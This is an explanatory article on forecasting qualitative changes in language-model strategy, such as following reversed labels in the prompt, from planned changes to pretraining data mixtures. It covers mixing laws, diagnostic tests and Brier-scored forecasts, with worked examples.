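# Forecasting qualitative behavior changes from planned changes in the pretraining data mix

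## What a data mixture is and what it means for a model to change strategy

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The text is divided into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that does come next. Success is usually measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability averaged over all positions, so a lower loss is better. For example, the loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gives the true next token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it gives it a probability of one quarter. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune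 the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples.

Developers decide what goes into the pretraining text. That decision affects how well the model predicts, and it can also affect how the model solves a problem.

### Domains and shares

A domain is a group of documents that developers treat as one source, such as code or encyclopedia articles. A domain's share is the fraction of training tokens that comes from it, and the mixture is the full set of shares. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents a mixture as a list of non-negative numbers, one per domain, that add up to one. Each number is the probability of drawing the next piece of training text from that domain.

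Since the shares add up to one, no share can rise alone. Take a run of one trillion tokens with 80% web text, 10% code and 10% reference works, and suppose the developer wants to double the code. The extra ten points can come from several places:

| Mixture | Web | Code | Reference works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Code doubled, web pays | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Code doubled, both pay in proportion | 71.1% | 20% | 8.9% |
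| Code doubled, reference works pay | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each of the last three rows doubles the share of code, and the bottom one also removes the reference works. If the resulting model answers factual questions badly, the cause may well be the missing encyclopedias rather than the added code. The other shares also fall if the code is added by lengthening the run. Adding 125 billion tokens of code to the original trillion keeps every web page and encyclopedia article but reduces their shares to exactly the figures in the third row. A forecast about "more code" therefore has to include the whole mixture before and after the change.

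The same constraint affects published experiments. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares a web-heavy mixture (65% web, 25% code, 10% curated sources such as Wikipedia and books) with a code-heavy one (25% web, 45% code, 30% curated sources). The shares of code and curated sources both rise by 20 percentage points, so a difference between the resulting models cannot be attributed to code alone.

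Real mixtures vary widely. The four that *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares range from cleaned web text with no code or mathematics to a mixture that is 15.0% code and mathematics combined. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining set of 5.9 trillion tokens for a family of open models. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses that set, lists its shares: 76.07% web pages, 13.57% scientific PDFs, 6.89% code, 2.56% mathematics, 0.86% papers from the arXiv preprint server and 0.04% Wikipedia. Even a tiny share of a very large run can be a lot of text. The Wikipedia portion is 2.7 billion tokens by *SwaFlow*'s count.

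### Scaling laws

Nobody can afford to try every candidate mixture at full size, so developers lean on small runs. They can do this because loss falls in a regular way as models and data grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form of this regularity, which in common notation reads

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to data. E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The two remaining terms are power laws: if α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would halve the term in N. A developer can fit the constants on a series of cheap proxy runs, meaning smaller or shorter training runs, and then calculate the loss of the target run, the full-scale run whose outcome is in question.

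The method has a mixed record. Two founding studies disagreed about how to use a larger compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that model size should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to methodological choices that affect small models most. Lourie and colleagues fitted their own laws on models of 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on one of 268 million. They saw no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. Even an accurate law of this kind doesn't distinguish between domains, because D counts only the total number of tokens. Predicting the effect of a changed mixture requires other formulas that include each domain's share.

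### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Researchers normally measure loss on held-out text from the same sources as the training text, which is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without supplying the cities' coordinates. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, using only questions in which all four cities were in the Americas or all four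 were elsewhere. The median model scored 0.89 on new questions of this kind, but scores on questions that mixed cities from the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Neither the pretraining loss nor the in-distribution score predicted which models would do better on the mixed questions.

A model can solve the same problem with a general or a specialized strategy. A general strategy also works on cases unlike those in training, while a specialized one relies on the particular cases or tasks in the training data. The two can give identical answers on cases like those in training.

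### Reversed film reviews

In-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, gives a clearer example of two competing strategies. Suppose a prompt contains two dozen film reviews, with every favorable one marked "Negative" and every hostile one marked "Positive", followed by an unmarked review that praises the cast. A model that infers the rule from the examples will answer "Negative", while one that relies on the words' usual meanings will answer "Positive". Inferring the rule is the general strategy because it works for any labeling a user might invent, whereas relying on memorized meanings works only where the labels mean what they meant in training. The general strategy is not always better, since a user who had mislabeled the examples by accident would prefer the answer based on the memorized meaning.

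In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on several model families. They scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a score well below 50% means the model followed the reversed labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% when all the labels in the examples were reversed, while the scores of small models hardly changed. They concluded that the ability to override memorized meanings emerges with size.

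Later results complicate that conclusion. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of about 1.2 billion weights picked up reversed labels on some tasks. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights followed reversed labels on film reviews 51.6% of the time after eight examples. That is close to chance and fits neither strategy, though more examples might have led it to follow the reversed labels more often. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that, with reversed labels on financial news, the shift to the prompt's labels took many more examples than a comparable shift of persona. Any claim about a model's strategy therefore applies only to a certain kind of prompt.

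Two models with nearly equal loss can differ on such prompts, and so can one model at two points in its training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave reversed-label prompts to a long series of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from the Olmo 3 runs. The checkpoints switched back and forth between the memorized labels and the prompt's labels, often abruptly, while loss and accuracy on ordinary tasks looked stable. The clearest example comes from a related test in which the answers to the example sums run 1, 2, 3 and the next sum breaks the sequence, so the model must calculate to get it right. The larger Olmo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

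Suppose the two strategies predict differently at one training token in a million, and the wrong one has a loss 5 units higher there. Switching to the wrong strategy would then raise the average loss by only 0.000005, far too little for anyone to notice.

The mixture did not change during those runs, and the documents came in random order, so a strategy can evidently come and go without any planned change in the data. But the choice of data can also affect strategy. Wen and colleagues continued pretraining a checkpoint of the larger model on text selected because it had favored either continuing the sequence or doing the sums in the original run. The model kept switching between the two when trained on randomly chosen text, while each selected set kept it to the intended behavior. The trial was small and used a single test, and selecting the text required knowing how the original run had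 gone. It is good evidence that data can change a model's strategy, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the change from the mixture's shares.

### Loss, score and strategy

A planned change to the data mixture raises three questions that are easy to confuse: how the loss will change, how the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) will change, and which strategy the model will use.

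The mixture's effect on loss is the best understood. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes formulas, fitted on small runs, that predict the loss on each domain from the domains' shares of the data.

Benchmark scores are less predictable. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks improve predictably with scale. *Olmo 3* notes that small models answer many mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions no better than chance, so a small proxy run provides little information about those skills. Lourie and colleagues do rely on the observation that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports a similar pattern for loss on test tasks and traces it to the pretraining data. This is little help to anyone planning a new mixture, because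 the plan changes the data.

The regularity also has exceptions even when the data stay the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, changed only the procedure that updates the weights and obtained models that had almost the same pretraining loss but differed by up to 15 points in accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied one training setting and found that the model with the lower pretraining loss sometimes reasoned worse after fine-tuning.

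Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores would not show which strategy a model uses. An ordinary film-review benchmark uses ordinary labels, so copying the nearest example and applying the prompt's rules give the same answer. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with made-up words in which the two strategies give different answers. Of 17 models, six mostly copied, eight mostly applied the rules and three fell in between. Size did not determine the strategy, since a 12-billion-weight model copied while a 1.7-billion-weight model applied the rules. During the training of OLMo-2-7B, the part of the prompt that governed the answer changed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, but accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion, so the score would not have revealed the change when it happened.

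Forecasting a qualitative change in behavior means answering the question about strategy, and a developer has reason to want the answer before the target run begins, partly because training is expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. Training the same model on five mixtures and keeping the best would be too expensive.

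Another reason is that the strategy seems to affect the results of later training. Wen and colleagues took an Olmo 3 checkpoint that had done well across their tests and a later one that had done badly, and gave both the same further training. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.8% for the later one. It was also more robust (53% compared with 21%) to attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

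Further training can also change a model's strategy, though not always in the way a developer wants. Wei and colleagues found that Google's PaLM models became less able to follow reversed labels after training on instructions. It is doubtful that further training can supply a general strategy that pretraining failed to build, at least in Yang and Park's simplified setting of cities. In one variant, they removed every statement linking a city in the Americas with a city elsewhere from the pretraining data. The resulting models failed on the mixed questions, and fine-tuning them on the missing statements did not fix this in any of 25 runs. Copying the internal representations of a model pretrained on the full data did help, but this requires a second pretraining run.

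## Stating the forecast so that it can be tested

Nobody could refute the prediction that extra code will make a model "less flexible", because almost any result would fit it. A testable forecast must specify six things before the target run begins. The table lists them for an invented case based on the reversed film reviews described above.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Code rises from 10% to 20% of training tokens, all of the increase in new files; web text falls from 80% to 70%; reference works stay at 10% |
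| Rival strategies | Follow the labels in the prompt (general) or the usual meanings of the words (specialized) |
| Diagnostic test | 400 prompts, each with 24 reversed-label reviews and one unlabeled review |
| Cutoff | The old-mixture model follows the prompt on at least two thirds of the test, the new-mixture model on at most one third |
| Scale | 7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens |
| Probability | 0.3 |

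A switch is a change in which strategy best describes the model's behavior. The cutoff makes this a yes-or-no outcome, and the gap between one third and two thirds keeps a small drift from counting as a switch. Testing for a switch requires two models, one trained on each mixture. Developers often already have the old-mixture model, but if it is smaller than the planned model or was trained for less time, the result could be due to that difference instead of the mixture.

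The forecast includes a token count because strategies can appear and disappear during a run, as they did in Olmo 3, so a forecast about "the finished model" could succeed or fail depending on when training stopped. Specifying the checkpoints in advance, such as the average of the last ten, reduces the role of luck and removes the temptation to pick a convenient checkpoint afterwards.

### What one new share changes

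The planned change needs more description than a list of shares, because a model never encounters a share as such. It encounters particular documents a certain number of times. The repetition count is the number of times the run passes over the same documents:

repetition count = share × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the collection

Suppose the run is one trillion tokens long and the developer's code collection holds 100 billion tokens, covering 20,000 programming tasks. Thirty files in the collection describe how a library function behaves. The developer can double the share of code by training on the same files twice or by collecting another 100 billion tokens. Assume that any new files cover only new tasks and never mention the function.

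| | Before | Doubled, same files | Doubled, new files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Repetition count | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Encounters with the fact | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Distinct programming tasks | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Both plans have the same shares, but they could well push the model in opposite directions. Repetition makes particular cases easier to memorize, while more distinct tasks (greater task diversity) make them harder to memorize and a general method more useful.

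The model also sees less of the domain whose share shrinks, and the losses fall mostly on rare material. If the web collection holds 1.6 trillion tokens, the run covers half of it at a share of 80% and about 44% at a share of 70%. A fact that appears on eight web pages then turns up 3.5 times on average instead of four. Of 100,000 tasks that appear on one page each, the run would include about 43,750 instead of 50,000.

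### Data that favor learning from the prompt

The arrangement of the data matters, as well as its repetition and task diversity. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences of images rather than text. Each sequence had eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character for the model to label.

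They varied the data's burstiness, the tendency of related items to cluster in one context instead of spreading out evenly. Ordinary text is bursty. For example, a surname may occur ten times in one news story and not at all in the next thousand. In the bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could get the label from the context. In the others, the characters were drawn at random, and the model generally had to rely on what it had learned earlier in training. Since labels never changed during training, memorizing them worked for both kinds of sequence.

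Chan and colleagues then tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model two unfamiliar characters, four times each, with labels assigned at random for that sequence. Memorized labels couldn't help, and guessing gave 50% accuracy. To test memory, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth character out of the first eight, so the model couldn't find its label by looking back.

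A higher proportion of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened memory. Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, had the same effect. In-context learning also improved when a character could have several labels but kept the same one within each sequence.

In these experiments, models that were good at one strategy were poor at the other. Chan and colleagues trained one model to be good at both by making some classes much more common than others, with the frequency of the xth most common class proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0 all classes are equally common, and the model learned only from context. Larger values of α weakened in-context learning and strengthened memory for the ten most common classes. At α = 1, roughly the value for words in natural languages, both were strong. The ten most common of the 12,800 classes in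 this experiment then make up about 29% of the data.

These were small models labeling pictures, so the exact values don't carry over to language models. But burstiness and skew are properties of documents, so a developer can compute them for the old and new mixtures before training and use them in the forecast.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) comes closer to real pretraining by training small models on web text. An attention head is a component of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a pattern it has seen only in the prompt. Whether the small models developed induction heads depended on how often pairs of adjacent tokens recurred and how reliably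 the second token followed the first. None formed when only 30% of the text chunks contained a natural repetition of a pair.

They could also predict when the heads would form. Their formula for the number of training tokens is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of text chunks in each update of the weights and C is the length of a chunk in tokens. With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 for models of 50 million to 7 billion weights. This is a real forecast of an abrupt internal change, but the formula has no term for the mixture. Nor does having the heads settle which strategy a model will use when the prompt conflicts with its memory.

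### The range and rarity of tasks

Ten thousand training tasks may all be similar, so *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) varied how different the tasks were from one another as well as how many there were. Each task was a linear rule, y = w·x, where the list of ten numbers w determined how to turn an input x into an output y. The model saw example inputs and outputs in its prompt and had to predict the output for a new input.

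Each task's w was a point on a sphere, and the training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A 15° cap was small and contained similar tasks, while a 180° cap covered the whole sphere. Models trained on caps of less than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and badly outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where there were no training tasks. Changing the number of layers or dimensions did not move this threshold, but adding noise to the outputs raised it to about 135°.

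The threshold is stricter than it may sound. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the general models could extend to only a small remaining region. Goddard and colleagues also trained at intervals of 15°, which limits how precisely they could locate the change.

Their method for locating the change is worth copying. They measured each model's error at many angles from the pole and divided the standard deviation of those errors by their mean. A general model has similar errors at all angles, so this ratio is low. They set the cutoff at 0.5, and because the ratio dropped steeply, other cutoffs would have put the change in almost the same place. In a separate set of 480 models, they varied the cap and the number of tasks together, and counted a normalized error below 0.01 as success. Some models failed on all new tasks, some succeeded only inside the cap,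 and some succeeded everywhere. A forecast with only the categories "memorizes" and "generalizes" would have no place for models that succeed only inside the cap.

Rare tasks matter for a related reason. A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which extreme cases, though uncommon, are much more frequent than under a bell curve. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derived a bound on how far an ideal learner will be from identifying the right task. Its main term is proportional to

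log(1/π(θ)) / T

where π(θ) is the density that the pretraining distribution gives to task θ and T is the number of data points in the prompt. A rarer task thus needs more examples. For a bell curve, this term grows with the square of the task's distance from the center, while for the heavy-tailed distributions they studied it grows only with the logarithm.

A second bound shows, however, that heavy tails increase the number of training tasks needed for reliable performance on new ones. Experiments on linear rules were consistent with both results. With unlimited training tasks, bell-curve training was best for test tasks near the center and heavy-tailed training was best for distant ones, but the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage when there were few training tasks. If this holds for text, a developer who trims many small, unusual sources to make room for a large one may see no harm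 on typical tasks but considerable harm on unusual ones.

Greater task diversity can hurt performance. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, solved a simplified transformer mathematically and found that additional training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks resembled them, but could increase it when the two were badly matched. The claim "more diverse data will make the model more general" therefore needs to specify the test tasks before it can count as a forecast.

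### Measuring the distance to each strategy

In some artificial settings, researchers can write down exactly what each strategy would predict. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, use this to place a model between the two. Let h be the model, G an ideal general predictor and M an ideal specialized predictor, and let d be a measure of the distance between two sets of predictions. Then

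r = (d(h,G) − d(h,M)) / d(G,M)

and the relative distance is (r + 1)/2. It is 0 when the model matches the general predictor and 1 when it matches the specialized one.

One of their settings involves drawing balls from urns. In a simplified version, suppose the training data came from only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. A prompt lists 18 draws, 12 red and 6 blue, and the model has to give the probability that the next ball is red.

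- The specialized predictor assumes that the balls come from one of the two familiar urns. Twelve reds in 18 draws are 4,096 times as likely from the mostly red urn, so its answer is almost exactly 0.80.
- The general predictor treats every proportion of red as equally likely beforehand. The standard formula for that assumption is (reds + 1)/(draws + 2), or 13/20, so its answer is 0.65.
- The trained model answers 0.68.

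If we measure distance as the difference in probability, the model is 0.03 from G and 0.12 from M, and G and M are 0.15 apart. So r = (0.03 − 0.12)/0.15 = −0.6 and the relative distance is 0.2, which means the model is much closer to the general strategy.

Two small changes to the example show how the measure can mislead. With nine red and nine blue draws, both predictors output 0.50, so the distance between them is zero and the relative distance is undefined. That prompt can't distinguish the strategies. If the model had output 0.95 on the original prompt, it would be 0.30 from G and 0.15 from M, for a relative distance of exactly 1. That value would suggest a perfect match with the specialized predictor, although the model's output matches neither predictor. Anyone using the measure should therefore also report the two plain distances, as Wurgaft and colleagues do.

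They calculate distances over the models' full predictions, using either Euclidean distance or symmetrized KL divergence, which sums the extra loss from using each set of predictions in place of the other. The results for models trained on different numbers of tasks and for different lengths of time are the basis of a theory of when models switch strategies.

### When no ideal predictor exists

A developer can write inputs on which the strategies give different answers and count how often the model gives each answer, even though nobody can specify the ideal general reader of film reviews. Such a set of inputs is a diagnostic test. Examples include the reversed reviews, the two tests by Chan and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues' tests on the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

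A good diagnostic test needs controls. The developer should also test the model on the ordinary version, because a model that can't tell praise from criticism will fail the reversed version whatever its strategy. Each label should be the right answer equally often, so that a habit of answering "Positive" isn't mistaken for a strategy. A separate category for answers that fit neither strategy also helps. If 220 of 400 answers follow the prompt, 140 follow the usual meanings and 40 do neither, the developer should report all three numbers. With 400 prompts, the standard error of a proportion near one half is about 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points means little.

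There may be more than two strategies to separate. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three in four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: relying on the weights, using relevant examples, and copying blindly from the prompt. One test puts several sentences and their translations in the prompt, including a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, then shuffles the translations so that each is paired with the wrong sentence. A model relying on its weights should ignore the examples and translate the sentence. A model using the most relevant example should repeat the translation attached to the paraphrase, and a model copying blindly may repeat any of the others.

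Malu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with randomly chosen examples in the prompt steadily reduced the models' use of relevant examples. Fine-tuning with similar examples preserved that use but led to more blind copying. In a test with only two categories, that copying could have looked like in-context learning. They studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and they describe the shuffled prompts as a stress test that no user would produce. Reversed reviews call for the same caution, because they can show which strategy a model uses when the test forces a conflict, but not how often such conflicts arise in use.

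### Sudden changes and all-or-nothing scores

If a forecast uses a cutoff, critics can object that the switch is only a product of the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this objection to reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Steady progress on each token looks like a sudden leap when only perfect answers count. If a model gets each of an answer's L tokens right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. For a five-token answer, accuracy rises from 3% to 17% as p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and to 59% when p reaches 0.9.

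Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of measuring accuracy, the leap became a smooth improvement. Testing on more questions showed that even the small models, which had seemed to score zero, did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They concluded that some of the reported leaps were artifacts, but did not rule out real ones.

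The objection applies fully to tests of strategy. Suppose one model gives the prompt's label a probability of 0.52 on every reversed review, and a second model gives it 0.48. If each model's answer is its more probable label, the first follows the prompt 100% of the time and the second never does. Under the table's cutoff this counts as a complete switch, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.04.

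Several later studies found leaps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer across checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Both improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic that still show jumps. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect leaps in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would fall below the formula's threshold, though most people would call the last step a leap.

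Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They tracked Pythia models, an open family with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes with ten seeds per size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. The timing differed from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement, so the model had changed internally, not just in its score.

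These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes on scores averaged over many questions, whereas Baherwani and colleagues mostly followed single models on single questions. Many small, sudden gains at different times can add up to a smooth average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives this explanation for why overall loss changes smoothly and recommends measuring each capability separately at every checkpoint.

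The practical remedy is to report, beside accuracy, the probability the model gives to each strategy's answer and the total it gives to everything else. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability goes to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A model that gives "Negative" 0.30, "Positive" 0.10 and other words 0.60 puts more probability on the prompt's label than on the alternative, but it mostly isn't doing the task.

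The cutoff in the invented forecast could then also require the average probability of the prompt's label to fall by at least 0.3. This would rule out the change from 0.52 to 0.48, but it would not prove that the model had begun to compute its answers differently. To establish that, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends comparing continuous scores, the course of learning and evidence about internal mechanisms across several model sizes and seeds.

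### Scoring the probability

The last part of the forecast is a probability, because the same plan can lead to different outcomes with different seeds. The Brier score is a common way to grade it. For a yes-or-no event, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same score to grade models' answers, but here it grades the forecaster.

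Suppose a developer could repeat a run ten times with different seeds, and the model switched in six of them. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 on each run with a switch and 0.49 on each run without one.

| Forecast | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 (a flat "yes") | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 | 0.40 |

If a fraction f of the runs switch and the forecast is p, the average score is f(1 − f) + (p − f)². The first term comes from chance, and no single probability for all ten runs can remove it. The second term is the penalty for a wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals f. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The flat "yes" is right more often than not but still scores far worse than a forecast of 0.6.

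In practice, a developer performs the target run once. A forecast of 0.7 will then score either 0.09 or 0.49, and we can learn little about the forecaster from either score. To judge a method, we need a series of forecasts, most of them necessarily about smaller runs, and a simple baseline to compare it with. If only one mixture change in 20 causes a switch, someone who answers 0.05 every time, without looking at the data, will average 0.0475. A method's low average is evidence of skill only if it is below that figure.

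## Predicting loss from the planned mixture

Most methods of predicting loss from each data source's share of the mixture involve training small models on different mixtures, fitting a formula to their losses, and using it to estimate the loss for untried mixtures. The methods differ mainly in the formula and in how they use the small models' results to predict the target run's loss.

### The data mixing law

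Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed the formula that much of the later work builds on or competes with. For a fixed model size and a fixed number of training tokens, the loss on domain i is

L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

where r_1 to r_M are the shares of the M training domains. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k_i sets the size of the part that the mixture does affect. Each t_ij describes how text from domain j affects the loss on domain i. A negative value means that more of domain j lowers that loss.

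If c = 2, k = 1, and t is −1.5 for the domain's own share and 0 for all the others, the loss is 2 + e^(−0.15), or 2.86, at a share of 0.1. It falls to 2.74 at a share of 0.2 and 2.55 at 0.4. Raising the share from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.12, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers it by only 0.19, so returns diminish. With none of the domain in the training data, the loss is only 3.00, which fits the observation that models learn something about each kind of text from the other kinds.

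The sign of a t value means nothing on its own, because only the differences between t values affect the predictions. The shares add up to one, so we can add the same number to every t, adjust k to match, and get exactly the same predictions. The example gives the same losses with t = 0 for the domain's own share, t = +1.5 for every other domain and k = 0.22. If a developer moves five percentage points of share from web text to code, the exponent changes by 0.05 × (t for code − t for web text). Because one constant is redundant, the formula has M + 1 independent constants for each loss it predicts, and a developer needs runs on at least M + 1 different mixtures to determine them.

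Ye and colleagues tested the formula by training models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web pages. They fitted the constants to 24 of the mixtures and predicted the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 for the loss on code, 0.007 for books and 0.008 for web pages. Guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses seen would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. In a larger experiment with five groups of domains, the loss on each group depended mostly on its own share, but dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and code and mathematics raised the loss on prose.

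The formula has no term for model size or training length. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that predicting loss for larger models therefore takes an additional set of runs. For these, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million weights on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. They used ordinary scaling laws to extrapolate each loss first to 100 billion tokens and then to a model of one billion weights, and fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. Training on the mixture they chose reached the default mixture's final loss in 73% as many steps.

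Eighty proxy runs is a lot for a model of that size. *Chameleon* (2025) introduces a method that needs one proxy run and about a hundredth of the computation. It also tests the shares from Ye and colleagues on a different text collection from the one they were chosen for. Those shares gave better results on scientific papers and code but worse results on books and web text. Because the collections differ, the comparison is weaker evidence about the formula than about the choice of target.

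One of their experiments comes close to forecasting a qualitative outcome. They continued training an existing model on a blend of its original data and Python code, to find the largest share of Python that would not damage what the model already knew. After fitting the law on four blends, they correctly predicted the share at which the loss on the original data would end at its starting value. That share is a critical value only in the sense that the loss, which varies smoothly with the share of Python, crosses its starting value there, and the model does not change abruptly on either side.

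### Adding model size and length of training

Ge, Ma and Chen (2024), in *BiMix*, combine a domain's share with the length of the run. In the notation of Gan and colleagues, their law is

L_i = (A_i / r_i^α_i) × (B_i / s^β_i + C_i)

where s is the number of training steps and the other symbols apart from r_i are fitted constants. The second factor falls as training continues, and the first scales it up or down according to the share. Ge and colleagues report errors below 0.2% when extrapolating losses, and an R² above 0.97 on unseen mixtures, meaning that the law accounts for more than 97% of the variation in their losses.

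The only share this law includes is the domain's own, so it predicts the same loss on code whether the developer makes room for the code by cutting web text or mathematics. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) consider this a flaw and tested how much it matters in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*. Using models with 200 million weights, they fitted BiMix and a formula that includes every domain's share to the same 25 mixtures, then predicted the losses for the remaining mixtures. On code, the average error was 2.26% for BiMix and 0.26% for the fuller formula. On books, the errors were 0.54% and 0.15%.

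Shukor and colleagues propose two laws of their own, both extensions of the standard scaling law. The first, which they call additive, is

L = E + 1/(C_1 r_1^γ_1 + … + C_M r_M^γ_M) + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is again the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Here the mixture changes only the floor toward which the loss falls. Every mixture gains the same amount from a larger model or a longer run, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. In the second law, which they call joint, A and B also depend on the shares. The mixture then affects how much the model gains from scale, and the best shares can change as the model grows.

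They fitted both laws on language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion weights and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion. The average errors were as follows:

| Loss on | Additive law | Joint law |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4 collection) | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| Code (GitHub) | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 4.45% | 2.09% |
| Average of all seven domains | 1.39% | 1.30% |

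Neither law is clearly better. The additive law had the smaller error in five of the seven domains, but the joint law did better where the additive law was worst. Small percentage errors can also matter. An error of 4.45% on a loss of 2.7 is 0.12, which is as large as the gain from doubling the domain's share in the worked example above.

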